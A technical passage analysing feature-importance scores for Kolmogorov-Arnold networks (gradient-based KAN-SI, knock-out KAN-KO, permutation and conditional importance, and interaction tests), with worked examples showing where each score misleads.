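The inner slopes take little compute because the spline bumps are local. Akazan and Mbingui note that for splines of degree p, at most p + 1 bumps have a nonzero slope at any point, so cubics have at most four, however fine the grid. On the cubic grid with five intervals between −1 and 1, the slope of the spline at x = 0.2 is (c_5 − c_3)/0.8. For the straight line y = x, this is (0.6 + 0.2)/0.8 = 1, and for a flat line, where the coefficients are equal, it is 0. The base branch adds w_b times the slope of SiLU, which standard software includes when it differentiates the whole network.

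Such software works backward from the output and finds the slopes for all features at once. According to Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, this takes no more computation than four to six evaluations of the function, regardless of the number of inputs. Akazan and Mbingui timed KAN-SI on a dataset of 53,940 diamonds. Training the network took 528 seconds, and computing KAN-SI then took 0.13 seconds.

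If a feature is uniformly distributed, the mean absolute slope of a curve is its total rise and fall divided by the width of the feature's range. On exp(sin(πx_1) + x_2²), with both features uniform between −1 and 1, the mean absolute slopes are 3.44 for x_1 and 2.18 for x_2. They would be 2 and 1 if a linear outer function replaced the exponential, but each feature's attribution score would stay the same.

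### No rewrite changes the score

KAN-SI depends only on the function f and the data. Multiplying a unit's inner curves by 0.1 divides their slopes by 10, but the stretched outer function is 10 times as steep, so the overall slope is unchanged. In the network that computes x_1 + x_2 from the hidden sums 3x_1 + x_2 and −2x_1, the slope for x_1 is 3 − 2 = 1. If x_3 enters one linear unit as 5x_3 and another as −5x_3, its slope is zero. In the multiplication family, the slope for x is y and the slope for y is x, whatever the value of t.

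The score is therefore implementation invariant, and an input that f ignores always scores zero. You could also compute KAN-SI for an MLP or any other differentiable model, since the splines only make the calculation convenient.

### Categories

Networks usually receive a category, such as the cut of a diamond, as one-hot dummies, a set of 0/1 columns with exactly one 1 in each row. Akazan and Mbingui compute a score for each dummy and add them up. This avoids choosing a reference level, but a slope is a poor description of a column with only two values.

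Suppose the curve for a dummy is 3x² − 2x³, which a cubic spline can reproduce exactly. The curve rises from 0 to 1 as the dummy switches on, but its slope is zero at both ends, so the dummy scores zero. A category that has no effect can also get a positive score. If a category has ten equally common levels and the model adds up the ten dummies, their sum is always 1, so the category never changes a prediction. But each dummy has a slope of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so the category scores 3. For categories, it would be safer to switch the level and measure how much the prediction changes.

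### An older measure with a guarantee

Engineers have long used averaged slopes to study computer simulations with many inputs. In the Morris method, they change one input at a time by a fairly large step and average the resulting changes in output. Later versions average absolute changes, so that rises and falls do not cancel. Kucherenko, Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues, in *Monte Carlo evaluation of derivative-based global sensitivity measures*, replaced the steps with derivatives. Kucherenko and Song (2016), in *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices*, credit that work with both the mean absolute derivative, which is KAN-SI before scaling, and the mean squared derivative:

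ν_j = E[(∂f/∂x_j)²]

The squared version puts a ceiling on a feature's total effect T_j, the share of output variance due to the feature and all its interactions. If the features are independent and x_j is uniform between 0 and 1, then

T_j ≤ ν_j / (π² · Var(f))

Sobol’ and Kucherenko (2009) established this result in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures and their link with global sensitivity indices*. For a feature uniform between a and b, the right side is multiplied by (b − a)². For a normally distributed feature, its variance replaces 1/π².

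Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2016) give a short derivation in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*. Let u be the part of f that involves x_j, including its interactions. With the other features held fixed, u averages zero over x_j. By the Poincaré inequality, the average square of such a function is at most a constant C times the average square of its slope, where C is 1/π² for a uniform feature between 0 and 1. Since u and f have the same slope in x_j, averaging both sides over the other features gives T_j · Var(f) ≤ C · ν_j.

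No smaller constant would work, because the upper bound is exact for cos(πx). For a function that is linear in x_j, the upper bound is 1.22 times the true total effect. Kucherenko and Song show that weighting each squared slope by x_j(1 − x_j)/2 gives another upper bound, which is exact in the linear case.

KAN-SI uses absolute slopes, so the guarantee does not apply to it. Suppose x_2 has a slope of 10 in 1% of rows, determined by another feature, and no effect in the rest, while x_3 has a slope of 0.5 everywhere. If both are uniform between 0 and 1, their mean absolute slopes are 0.1 and 0.5, but x_2 accounts for four times as much variance. Squaring the same gradients before averaging would rank x_2 first, with no extra gradient computation.

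Even with squares, the ceiling is more useful for ruling features out than for ranking them. In *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*, Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012) extended the inequality to many other distributions and tested it on a function with 20 inputs. Inputs 11 to 14 had total effects of at most 0.003 and ceilings of at most 0.014. Among the influential inputs, number 9 had the largest total effect, 0.192, and a ceiling of 0.230. Number 3 had a smaller total effect, 0.165, but a ceiling of 7.98, which is useless because a total effect cannot exceed 1. Kucherenko and Iooss conclude that small values identify unimportant inputs, but that rankings of the important ones can differ greatly from rankings by total effect when the model is highly nonlinear.

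The ranking can also depend on how a researcher prepares the data. Roustant and colleagues consider x_1 + x_2 with normally distributed inputs, then replace each input by its percentile. The total effects stay at 1/2 each, but the mean squared and mean absolute slopes both become infinite, because near the 0th and 100th percentiles a tiny change in percentile is a large change in value. A trained spline has finite slopes, but its scores can still change a lot when someone replaces standardized features with percentiles.

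### A small ripple can outrank a large trend

Let x_1 and x_2 be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let

f = x_1 + 0.1·sin(50x_2)

The slope for x_1 is always 1. The slope for x_2 is 5cos(50x_2), which averages about 3.2 in absolute value.

| | x_1 | x_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute slope | 1 | 3.2 |
| Share of normalized KAN-SI | 24% | 76% |
| Variance contributed | 0.083 | 0.005 |
| Total effect | 0.94 | 0.06 |
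| Ceiling on total effect from squared slopes | 1.15 | 14.3 |

KAN-SI ranks x_2 first by a wide margin, although x_1 accounts for 94% of the variance. The curve for x_2 stays within 0.1 of zero, but it goes up and down about eight times, and the mean absolute slope counts every rise and fall. The inequality still holds, but it gives no information about x_2 because an upper bound of 14.3 allows any total effect.

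The score is accurate for tiny changes, since a tiny change in x_2 moves this prediction more than an equal change in x_1. That could matter to someone worried about measurement error, but the ranking is wrong for feature selection. Going back to larger steps, as in the Morris method, corrects the ranking in this example. With a step of 0.3, the average absolute change per unit of x_2 is about 0.4, while for x_1 it is still 1. Kucherenko and Iooss consider it a drawback of the Morris method that large steps miss fine detail, but here the fine detail distorts the ranking.

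A KAN's grid largely determines whether it can learn such a ripple. A cubic spline with five intervals has eight coefficients, and its slope can change sign at most six times. The curve for x_2 turns 16 times between 0 and 1, so no single spline on that grid can follow it, but a spline with 200 intervals easily could. Akazan and Mbingui used a coarse grid of five knots between −1 and 1, which partly protects their scores. However, an outer function can still fold an inner curve back on itself and multiply the number of turns.

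Ripples are also common when the target has none. In *KANs need curvature*, Bagrow (2026) trained KANs with ten grid intervals on sin(x + y²). The networks fitted well, but many of their curves had sharp kinks and oscillations that looked nothing like the smooth parts of the formula. The usual sparsity penalty did not help, because it is the same for a smooth curve and a jagged one of equal average size.

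Bagrow proposes penalizing curvature instead, mainly through the squared second differences of the spline coefficients (c_{k+1} − 2c_k + c_{k−1}). Networks trained this way had the smoothest curves on all 14 physics formulas tested, usually with similar accuracy. The benefit was largest on fine grids. With 200 intervals and one common optimizer, an unpenalized network failed on exp(sin(πx_1) + x_2²), with a test error of about 0.5, while the penalized network reached about 0.001. These experiments measured the roughness of individual edges, not KAN-SI. Bagrow proves that, under some conditions, the penalty also limits the curvature of the whole function. However, rough edges do not always make a rough function, because their oscillations may cancel.

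### A good fit can have the wrong slopes

Training normally compares the network's outputs with the data and never checks its slopes. Suppose the true function is f, and a network learns

f + ε·sin(x/ε)

for some small ε. Its predictions are wrong by at most ε, but its slope is wrong by cos(x/ε), which reaches 1 however small ε is. *KAN 2.0* uses this construction to warn about tests based on second derivatives, where the error grows without limit as ε shrinks. The paper considers such extreme cases unlikely in practice but says that its methods need smooth functions.

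The ripple distorts KAN-SI scores mainly for irrelevant features. If x does not affect f, the ripple gives it a mean absolute slope of about 0.64. With ε = 0.001, that feature accounts for a variance of only 0.0000005, too little to show up in the test error. If the true slope is 1, the learned slope is 1 + cos(x/ε), which is never negative, so its mean absolute value is still about 1. Low test error therefore does not establish that a gradient ranking is right. Repeating the calculation with larger steps is a simple check, because a ripple of height 0.001 can hardly affect a slope measured over a step of 0.1.

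### Steps, gaps and correlated features

Thresholds cause the opposite problem. Suppose the prediction rises from 0 to 1 over an interval of width 0.001 around x = 0.5. The slope there is 1,000, so if x is uniform on [0, 1], the exact average slope is 1. A straight line from 0 to 1 has the same average, although the step has three times the variance. With 500 rows of data, there is a 61% chance that no row lands in the interval and the estimated score is zero. If exactly one row does, the estimate is 2.

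A threshold can make KAN-SI give a score of zero to the only feature that matters. In the last section's coin-flip example, the prediction is exactly x_2, but the outer function is flat at every value the hidden sum can take. The slope is therefore zero at every row, and KAN-SI scores x_2 at zero along with x_1, which correctly gets zero. Classifiers have a milder version of this problem. When the predicted probability is close to 0 or 1, its slope is close to zero even if the underlying score is still changing steeply, so a researcher should report which of the two KAN-SI differentiates.

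The inequality for total effects does not help in these cases. Roustant and colleagues point out that it fails when a feature's values all lie either between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. A smooth function can be 0 on the first interval and 1 on the second, rising only in the gap, where there are no data. Its slope is then zero at every data point, and no constant makes the inequality true. The inequality may also fail for heavy-tailed features, according to *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024).

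Correlated features cause another problem for gradient scores. A partial derivative measures how the output changes when one feature changes and the others stay fixed. If x_2 is a near-copy of x_1, the data contain almost no examples of one changing without the other, so training barely constrains the individual slopes. The functions x_1 and 10x_1 − 9x_2 give the same predictions, and therefore the same prediction error, whenever x_1 = x_2. However, their mean absolute slopes with respect to x_1 and x_2 are 1 and 0 for the first function and 10 and 9 for the second. Implementation invariance does not prevent this, because these are different functions that agree only where x_1 = x_2. A sparsity penalty or a simpler network may favor the first function.

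## Scores from knocking a feature out

Slopes measure the effect of tiny changes in a feature, so they can miss a step that falls between data points. Akazan and Mbingui's fourth score, KAN-KO (for "knock-out"), is based on a large change instead. It measures how much worse the predictions become when all of a feature's first-layer curves are deleted from the trained network.

### Definition

Let L be the average loss of the trained network. To knock out feature j, set its first-layer spline coefficients and base weights to zero, keep every other parameter, and do not retrain. If the resulting network has loss L_j, then

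Δ_j = max(0, L_j − L)

KAN-KO of x_j = Δ_j / (Δ_1 + … + Δ_n + δ)

where δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An appendix to the same paper mentions zeroing only the spline parameters. That version would leave the base branch running, so a feature with a nearly linear effect could partly survive its own knock-out.

The score takes one extra pass through the data per feature. In Akazan and Mbingui's timings on the diamonds data, it took 0.43 seconds, compared with 52 seconds for permutation importance with a random forest.

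Several of the rewrites that change other scores do not change the knockout score. Rescaling a unit's inner curves has no effect on it, because a deleted curve is zero at any scale. If a feature's paths through linear units cancel, deleting its curves changes no predictions, so the feature correctly scores zero.

### What clipping hides

The appendix states that Δ_j is never negative, even without clipping. This would be true on the training data if training had reached the lowest possible loss, because the knocked-out network is one that training could have produced. Δ_j can be negative on held-out data, or if training stopped short of that minimum.

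Suppose deleting an irrelevant feature changes the measured loss only by chance, with a standard error of 0.01. The changes average zero, but clipping sets the negative ones to zero, which raises the average to about 0.004. With 50 such features and one relevant feature whose deletion raises the loss by 0.1, the irrelevant features together get about two thirds of the normalized importance. Averaging over repeated runs does not help if you clip each run first.

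Clipping negative scores to zero also hides features that may be harming predictions. If a network has fitted chance patterns in a feature, deleting that feature's curves can improve predictions on new data. Fisher and colleagues describe another way to get a negative score, in which a model treats a feature as positively related to the outcome when the relationship is negative. They show that a better model usually exists in such cases. Someone selecting features would want to drop these harmful ones first, but KAN-KO gives them the same zero as features the network ignores. Akazan and Mbingui break ties arbitrarily when they select a fixed number of top features, so harmful features may be selected. Reporting the unclipped difference with its standard error would avoid these problems.

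### Zero is an arbitrary baseline

Suppose a network with one hidden unit predicts y = x_1 perfectly, where x_1 has mean 0 and variance 1. The curve for x_1 is x_1 itself, the curve for x_2 is the constant 5, and the outer function subtracts 5, so x_2 has no effect on the prediction. But deleting the curve for x_2 shifts every prediction by −5 and raises the mean squared error from 0 to 25, while deleting the curve for x_1 raises it only to 1. KAN-KO therefore assigns 96% of the importance to x_2.

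The same thing happens whenever the outer functions are linear. Let h_j be everything that feature j contributes to the output. If the network's errors are uncorrelated with h_j, then

L_j − L = E[h_j²] = Var(h_j) + (mean of h_j)²

This is the energy of the feature's combined curve, so a constant counts as importance, just as it does in the coefficient norms.

A nonlinear outer function can also distort the score. In exp(sin(πx_1) + x_2²), with both features uniform between −1 and 1, setting the x_2² curve to zero has the same effect as setting x_2 to 0 in every row, where the parabola is lowest. KAN-KO gives x_2 a share of 36%. If the network had stored the curve as x_2² − 1/3 and adjusted the outer function to keep the output the same, the share would be 23%.

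A real KAN may behave even less predictably. In the first example, the hidden sum stays near 5 during training, so the outer spline's grid covers values around 5. Deleting the constant moves the sum to around 0, where the outer spline may be zero, leaving only the base branch.

Researchers who study language models face the same problem when they disable parts of a network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is "an arbitrary value to the model" and that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish deletion, which removes information the network needs, from spoofing, which inserts false information and can put the network in a state that never occurred in training. To reduce spoofing, they replace a component's output with the constant that does the least harm. On a sentence-completion task in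 the small language model GPT-2-small, the resulting rise in loss for the median component was 33% of the rise from using the mean and only 11% of the rise from using zero, so most of what the zero method measured there was spoofing.

Zero is a less arbitrary baseline in a KAN trained with the usual sparsity penalty, which pulls the median of each curve toward zero. It is also the right baseline for pruning, because setting an edge's output to zero has the same effect as deleting the edge and changing nothing else.

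### Means, shuffles and refits

| What you do | Question it answers | Extra cost | Representation-dependent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the curves to zero (KAN-KO) | What would deleting these edges cost? | One pass per feature | Yes |
| Set each curve to its mean | How much does the network use the variation in these curves? | One pass per feature, plus one to find the means | Yes, but not through shifts |
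| Shuffle the feature's values | How much does this network need the right value in each row? | One pass per shuffle | No |
| Train again without the feature | What does the feature add to the others? | One training run per feature | No, but it depends on the training method |

Replacing a curve with its mean fixes the first example, because a constant curve does not change and x_2 scores zero. In a network with one hidden unit, at least two active features and a strictly monotone outer function, the score no longer depends on how the network is written, because two such networks that compute the same function can differ only by shifts and scales.

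With several units, the score can still depend on how the network computes the function. The section on rewriting gives two ways of computing xy. Suppose x and y are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. In the network that uses ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, replacing the curves for x by their means makes every prediction 0, and the mean squared error rises to 1. In the one that uses ((x + y)² − (x² + y²))/2, one of the curves for x is a parabola with mean 1, so the same replacement makes every prediction −1/2, and the error rises to 1.25.

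Li and Janson's least harmful constants have a similar weakness if you choose one for each hidden unit. Suppose a single unit computes (x_1 + x_2)² from independent standard normal inputs. Knocking out x_1 with the best constant gives a mean squared error of 7. If two identical units each contribute half of the output, the network computes the same function, but you can choose two different constants, and the error falls to 6.

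Shuffling changes only the input, so networks that compute the same function get the same score. On the exponential example, shuffling gives x_2 a share of 24%, in proportion to the total effects. The score from a single shuffle is noisy. Fisher and colleagues reduce the noise by combining each row's value of the feature with every other row or, with less computation, by swapping values between two halves of the data.

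Refitting takes far longer. On the diamonds data, training a new KAN without each of the ten features in turn would take about an hour and a half. Fisher and colleagues call the result "algorithm reliance" because it compares two models and does not measure how much either one relies on the feature. The difference is also partly due to chance, since two training runs can end at different losses even with the same features.

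### Two copies of one feature

Suppose the outcome is y = 2z, where z has mean 0 and variance 1, and both features equal z. One network learns x_1 + x_2 and another learns 2x_1. Both predict perfectly. The table gives the rise in squared error for x_1 and x_2:

| | Network computes x_1 + x_2 | Network computes 2x_1 |
|---|---|---|
| Curves set to zero (KAN-KO before normalization) | 1 and 1 | 4 and 0 |
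| Feature shuffled | 2 and 2 | 8 and 0 |
| Network refitted without the feature | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

In the first network, deleting x_1 leaves the prediction z, which is wrong by z. The average of z² is 1, so the mean squared error is 1. In the second, deleting x_1 leaves 0, which is wrong by 2z, so the mean squared error is 4. Deleting either feature and refitting the network adds no error, because the new network uses the other copy.

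More data would not settle which knock-out scores are right, because any network of the form ax_1 + (2 − a)x_2 also predicts perfectly, and its knock-out scores are a² and (2 − a)². At a = 5 they are 25 and 9, although the outcome's variance is only 4. Shuffling does not settle the question either because, as with gradient scores, the networks are different functions.

Training determines which of them the network learns. A penalty on squared coefficients favors x_1 + x_2, since 1² + 1² is less than 2². The entropy term in the sparsity penalty of Liu, Wang and colleagues favors 2x_1, since the term is lowest when everything is on one edge. The designer's choice of penalty can therefore determine whether x_2 gets half of the total score or none.

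The zeros from refitting correctly show that you can drop either feature, but dropping both raises the error to 4, so you cannot remove every feature that scores zero. Shapley importance, as *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines it, avoids this problem by averaging what a feature adds to every possible subset of the others. Here x_1 adds 4 to the empty set and 0 once x_2 is present, so each copy scores 2, whichever network you trained. This method requires estimating the best achievable loss for every subset, and ten features have 1,024 subsets.

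### Shuffling produces rows that could not exist

Exact copies are rare, but strong correlation causes a related problem. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that if a model includes both sex and pregnancy status, shuffling pregnancy status tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. The training data contain no pregnant men, so the score depends on how the model extrapolates.

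Hooker and Mentch tested this on an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 had a weight of 1, and feature 9 had a weight of 1.2. When all the features were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear models ranked them correctly. When features 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9, random forests and neural networks ranked those two above features 3 to 5, and often above feature 9. The linear models kept the correct order. Hooker and Mentch attribute the errors to the regions without data, where random forests' predictions were systematically wrong and neural networks' predictions varied widely from one training run to the next.

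These experiments did not include KANs, but a KAN could also go wrong. Suppose x_1 and x_2 are nearly identical and a hidden unit receives x_1 − x_2, which stays close to zero throughout training. Shuffling either feature spreads this difference over a wide range, where the outer spline was not fitted to any data. Setting either feature's curve to zero does the same, so KAN-KO extrapolates too.

The distortion can be large. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, fitted a linear regression with pairwise interactions to Boston house prices. Shuffling one feature, ZN (zoning for large lots), raised the squared error by about 220. Always guessing the average price would give an error of about 84, the variance of the prices. When they restricted the shuffling to plausible values, the rise fell to 0.72, and ZN was no longer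 the top feature. Their random forest was barely affected.

### Conditional importance

The restricted shuffle replaces a feature's value with one that is plausible given the other features. Borgonovo and colleagues first convert each feature to a normal distribution. They then predict the feature from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors among the rows, and convert the result back. This requires a second model for each feature but not a new KAN. *TRIP* (2025) offers a statistical test for whether ordinary shuffling has inflated the scores. In its simulations, features that were independent of the rest scored about the same under both methods.

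Conditional shuffling also measures something different. In the example with two copies, each feature determines the other, so conditional shuffling leaves both unchanged. Both features therefore score zero in both networks, even in the one that computes 2x_1 and uses only x_1. Hooker and Mentch prove that for linear models whose features also depend on each other linearly, conditional shuffling gives about twice the score from refitting, because both measure the part of a feature that the others can't predict.

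*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) argues that conditional shuffling can substantially underestimate the importance of highly correlated features. In the ten-feature test, the true conditional importance of feature 1 falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when its correlation with feature 2 rises from 0 to 0.9, although its weight in the formula is still 1. The lower figure correctly measures the feature's unique information but understates its effect on the prediction. Borgonovo and colleagues captured that effect better by taking small steps in each feature and averaging the squared changes per unit of the feature. By this measure, features 1 to 5 were equally important at both correlations.

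### One network or all the good ones

The range of reliance that Fisher and colleagues recommend covers the Rashomon set, which is every model that predicts nearly as well as the best. You can discard a feature with little loss of accuracy if even the highest value in its range is small, whereas every good model relies on the feature if even the lowest value is large. In the example with two copies, if neither weight can be negative, the shuffling score of each feature ranges from 0 to 8, so a good model may rely on either copy entirely or not at all.

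*From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) applies a method very close to KAN-KO to a set of sparse linear models. It drops a feature's fitted contribution from each saved model and records the rise in loss. In one experiment, feature 599 appeared where the researchers expected feature 600. The two had similar scores, which suggested that they were nearly interchangeable, though a single model might have shown only one of them.

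The range depends on which models you include. For one feature in *CASHomon Sets* (2026), scaled importance was close to 0 or close to 1 in most models from a set of near-optimal decision trees. In a set that included other kinds of model, most values were between 0.25 and 0.6. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) found that existing importance measures for such sets can be unstable. Fisher and colleagues describe computing the exact range for neural networks as an open problem. You can train many KANs and compare them, but this covers only the networks that your training method tends to produce.

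When there are several good models to choose from, people can also abuse that choice by picking one because its explanation is convenient, which is called "x-hacking". Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Equally Good, Yet Different* by comparing two automated machine-learning tools on 28 datasets. The near-optimal models from AutoGluon mostly agreed on which features mattered, while those from H2O agreed much less, which gave H2O users more explanations to choose from.

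Even so, an auditor sometimes wants to know what one particular network relies on. Caraker and colleagues give the example of a credit model in which income and the debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated. Across 20 retrainings, income can be the top feature about half the time and the debt ratio the other half. They conclude that a compliance report based on one model is a coin flip. That criticism is fair if the report describes what drives credit risk, but a lender makes its decisions with one of those 20 models, and what that model uses affects applicants. Chen and colleagues take the same view of loan decisions.

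Suppose the lender's network computes 2x_1 and the law forbids using x_1. Refitting and conditional shuffling both give x_1 a score of zero, so an auditor relying on them would clear a network that uses only x_1. KAN-KO and ordinary shuffling both reveal the violation. Ordinary shuffling is safer because an offset in the curves cannot affect it. The auditor would need to repeat the test whenever the lender retrains, since the next network could compute x_1 + x_2 and make the same predictions.

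## Interactions between features, and what a single curve shows

All the scores so far give each feature one number. But two features can interact, meaning the effect of one depends on the value of the other. In the function x_1·x_2, raising x_1 raises the output when x_2 is positive and lowers it when x_2 is negative. Neither a single number nor a single curve for x_1 can show this.

### Where a KAN keeps its interactions

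A hidden unit only adds up its incoming curves, and addition creates no interaction. In a two-layer KAN, interactions can therefore come only from the outer functions. Consider a network whose two hidden units receive x_1 + x_2 and x_1 − x_2. Its output depends on what the outer functions do with these sums:

| Outer functions | Output | Role of the features |
|---|---|---|
| u²/4 and −u²/4 | x_1·x_2 | They interact |
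| u/2 and u/2 | x_1 | x_2 is irrelevant |
| u and 0 | x_1 + x_2 | Each has a separate effect |

The three networks have identical first layers, so no score computed from the first layer alone can tell them apart. Coefficient norms, edge sizes and the variances of the inner curves all give each feature half of the importance, even in the network that ignores x_2. The first network is realistic, since *KAN 2.0* trained a KAN to multiply two numbers and got the same solution.

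The mixed derivative shows where the interaction comes from. It measures how fast the slope for x_j changes as x_k changes:

∂²f/∂x_j∂x_k = Σ_q g_q″(u_q) · ψ_qj′(x_j) · ψ_qk′(x_k)

A linear outer function has g″ = 0 and contributes nothing to the mixed derivative. In the multiplication network, each unit contributes 1/2, so the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere. Curved outer functions do not guarantee an interaction, though, because the contributions of different units can cancel. If the first layer stays the same but both outer functions are u²/2, the network computes x_1² + x_2², which has no interaction.

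### What the whole-network scores register

The next table gives scores for the three networks when the two features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and every prediction is correct. Each cell lists the score for x_1 first.

| | x_1·x_2 | x_1 | x_1 + x_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution score | 0.84 and 0.84 | 1 and 1 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| Mean absolute slope | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
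| Rise in loss from deleting one feature's curves | 1/9 and 1/9 | 1/3 and 0 | 1/3 and 1/3 |
| Rise in loss from deleting both | 1/9 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The attribution score uses the outer functions but adds up paths without their signs, so it still scores the irrelevant x_2 as high as x_1. The gradient and knock-out scores correctly assign x_2 zero. They also register interactions, in the sense that they assign both factors of the product a positive score although neither has a main effect.

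However, the scores do not show whether features interact. After normalization, both scores give each of the two features 50%, whether the function is the product or the sum. This distinction matters when choosing features, because dropping x_2 destroys the whole product but only half of the sum's variance.

### Knocking out two features together

Deleting both features' curves at once distinguishes the sum from the product. For the sum, the joint deletion raises the error by 2/3, which equals the total increase from the two single deletions. For the product, the joint deletion raises the error by 1/9, while the increases from the single deletions add up to 2/9. Deleting x_1 already reduces the product to zero, so deleting x_2 as well doesn't increase the error further.

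This comparison can suggest an interaction where there is none. In the network that computes x_1² + x_2², deleting either feature raises the squared error by 1/5, but deleting both raises it by 28/45, or about 0.62. Both deletions lower the average prediction, and squared error penalizes one large shift more than two small ones. Correlation between features can also cause a false alarm. In the last section's example with two copies of one feature, the network that computes x_1 + x_2 is purely additive, yet each single deletion raises the error by 1 and the joint deletion raises it by 4.

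If the features are independent, shuffling them instead of deleting their curves fixes the first problem. For a model that predicts perfectly, the sum of the increases in error from shuffling each feature alone, minus the increase from shuffling both, then equals twice the variance from interactions that involve both features. This difference is 2/9 for the product and zero for both additive functions.

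Comparing predictions instead of losses also deals with the second problem. Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, takes two rows of data, (a, b) and (a′, b′), swaps one feature between them, and calculates

Q = f(a, b) − f(a′, b) − f(a, b′) + f(a′, b′)

For an additive function, every term cancels and Q is zero, even if the features are correlated. For the product, Q = (a − a′)(b − b′). With more than two features, b stands for all the others, so Q includes every interaction that involves the swapped feature. If the features are independent, the average of Q² is four times the variance that these interactions contribute. Computing Q takes four evaluations of the network for each pair of rows, or eight to test one particular pair of features.

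Two of the four points mix values from different rows, so when features are strongly correlated, Q can reflect how the network extrapolates, as shuffling scores can.

A network can also contain interactions that it barely needs to fit the data. Di Cecco trained ordinary neural networks on California house prices and added the average of Q² to the loss as a penalty. A light penalty removed 91% of the measured interaction and raised the test error by only 0.008, from 0.370. Across four datasets, the strength of a feature's interactions before the penalty poorly predicted which interactions remained afterward. These networks were not KANs, but the result is a reason to treat an interaction score as a description of one trained network.

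### The separability test

*KAN 2.0* tests for interactions using the mixed derivatives of the whole network, f. If all the mixed derivatives between two groups of features are zero, f is a sum of one function for each group. The same test on log|f| detects products, because the logarithm turns a product into a sum.

A third version detects functions of the form F(g + h), where g and h use different features, by checking whether the ratio of two slopes splits into one factor for g's features and one for h's. For exp(sin(πx_1) + x_2²), the ratio is πcos(πx_1)/(2x_2), which splits this way, so the test indicates that the features' contributions are added before the exponential is applied.

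Whether two features interact depends on the scale of the output. In this example, they interact in f but not in log f. Similarly, features whose effects add in a classifier's log-odds, its usual raw output, generally interact in the predicted probability.

The test does not require a KAN. On two formulas, both a KAN and an MLP ended training with the correct structure. But early in training on sin(x_1)/√(x_2² + x_3²), both looked like products of three one-variable functions, which is more structure than the formula has. *KAN 2.0* warns that results can depend on the random seed and on the threshold for treating a derivative as zero.

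Because the test relies on second derivatives, it is also vulnerable to small ripples like those in the section on gradient scores. Suppose the true function is x_1 + x_2 and the network learns

x_1 + x_2 + ε²·sin(x_1/ε)·sin(x_2/ε)

With ε = 0.01, no prediction is wrong by more than 0.0001, yet the mixed derivative reaches 1, as large as for x_1·x_2. The swap test is much less sensitive to such errors, because this ripple can change Q by at most 0.0004.

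Piecewise linear networks cause the opposite error. Di Cecco points out that their mixed derivatives are zero almost everywhere, because the interactions occur at the kinks. The separability test would therefore miss every interaction in a KAN with piecewise linear edge functions. Cubic splines avoid this problem because their second derivatives are continuous.

### Multiplication nodes

Another approach is to make interactions visible in the network itself. The multiplication nodes in *KAN 2.0* take two incoming sums and multiply them, while the ordinary nodes beside them pass their sums on unchanged. The multiplication step has no trainable parameters, so the usual sparsity penalties still work. Trained on xy, such a network used one multiplication node, and all its learned curves were straight lines. Without these nodes, a KAN has to use a less obvious identity. One that works when x and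 y can be negative is

xy = exp(log(x + c) + log(y + c)) − c(x + y) − c²

for a large enough constant c.

A multiplication node shows that features may interact, but not how strongly. If it computes (x_1 + 10)(x_2 + 10), with both features uniform between −1 and 1, the interaction accounts for only 0.2% of the variance. The rest comes from the separate terms 10x_1 and 10x_2. If one factor is constant, there is no interaction. Features can also interact without a multiplication node, because curved outer functions can create interactions.

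### Shapley and variance-based indices

Shapley interaction indices measure what two features contribute together beyond their separate contributions. If v(S) is the prediction when the model knows only the features in S, the interaction of j and k is

v(S with both) − v(S with j) − v(S with k) + v(S)

averaged over subsets S of the other features. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) describes these alternating signs as a discrete second-order difference. The swap test has the same form, but the Shapley index removes features where the swap test exchanges their values.

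The index gives the sign and strength of an interaction, but not its kind. For example, two different interactions can give the same index when features x_1 and x_2 are both on and the baseline is "off". If the output is 1 when at least one feature is on, the index is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because each feature can substitute for the other. If the output is 1 only when x_1 is on and x_2 is off, the index is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1, because x_2 switches off the effect of x_1. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) notes that existing measures do not distinguish these two cases.

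Variance-based indices describe the whole dataset. The share for a pair is Var(f_jk)/Var(f), where f_jk is the pair's term in the Sobol decomposition. It is 1 for the product and 0 for the other two networks in the first table. For most models, computing the pair terms means averaging over all the other features at once. Cheon, Joo and Lee (2026) show in *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov-Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* that a two-layer KAN makes this easier.

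MJBoost is a sum of hidden units, each with its own inner curves and learned outer function. It uses boosting, which adds small models one at a time, each fitted to the errors that remain. A unit's output depends on its features only through the sum of their inner curves. To average over some of the features, you need only the distribution of their part of the sum, which you can get by combining the distributions of the individual curves' values. This calculation treats the features as independent. It also applies to an ordinary two-layer KAN, which has the same form.

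In the multiplication network, averaging the first unit over x_2 gives x_1²/4 + 1/12, and averaging the second gives −x_1²/4 − 1/12. The two parabolas cancel, so x_1 has no main effect on the output, although it has one in each unit.

Cheon and colleagues checked the method on formulas with known variance shares. The shares in their fitted models were within 0.04 of the true ones for interactions of up to six features in two families of formulas, and up to four features in pure products. On 35 public regression tasks, main effects and pairwise interactions together explained a median of 99.2% of the variance in the model's predictions.

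Interactions that account for a small share of the variance can still affect accuracy. Removing all interactions of three or more features raised the test error by a median of 4.1%, but by 252% on data from a naval propulsion plant. When a model is very accurate, even 1% of the variance can be much larger than its remaining error.

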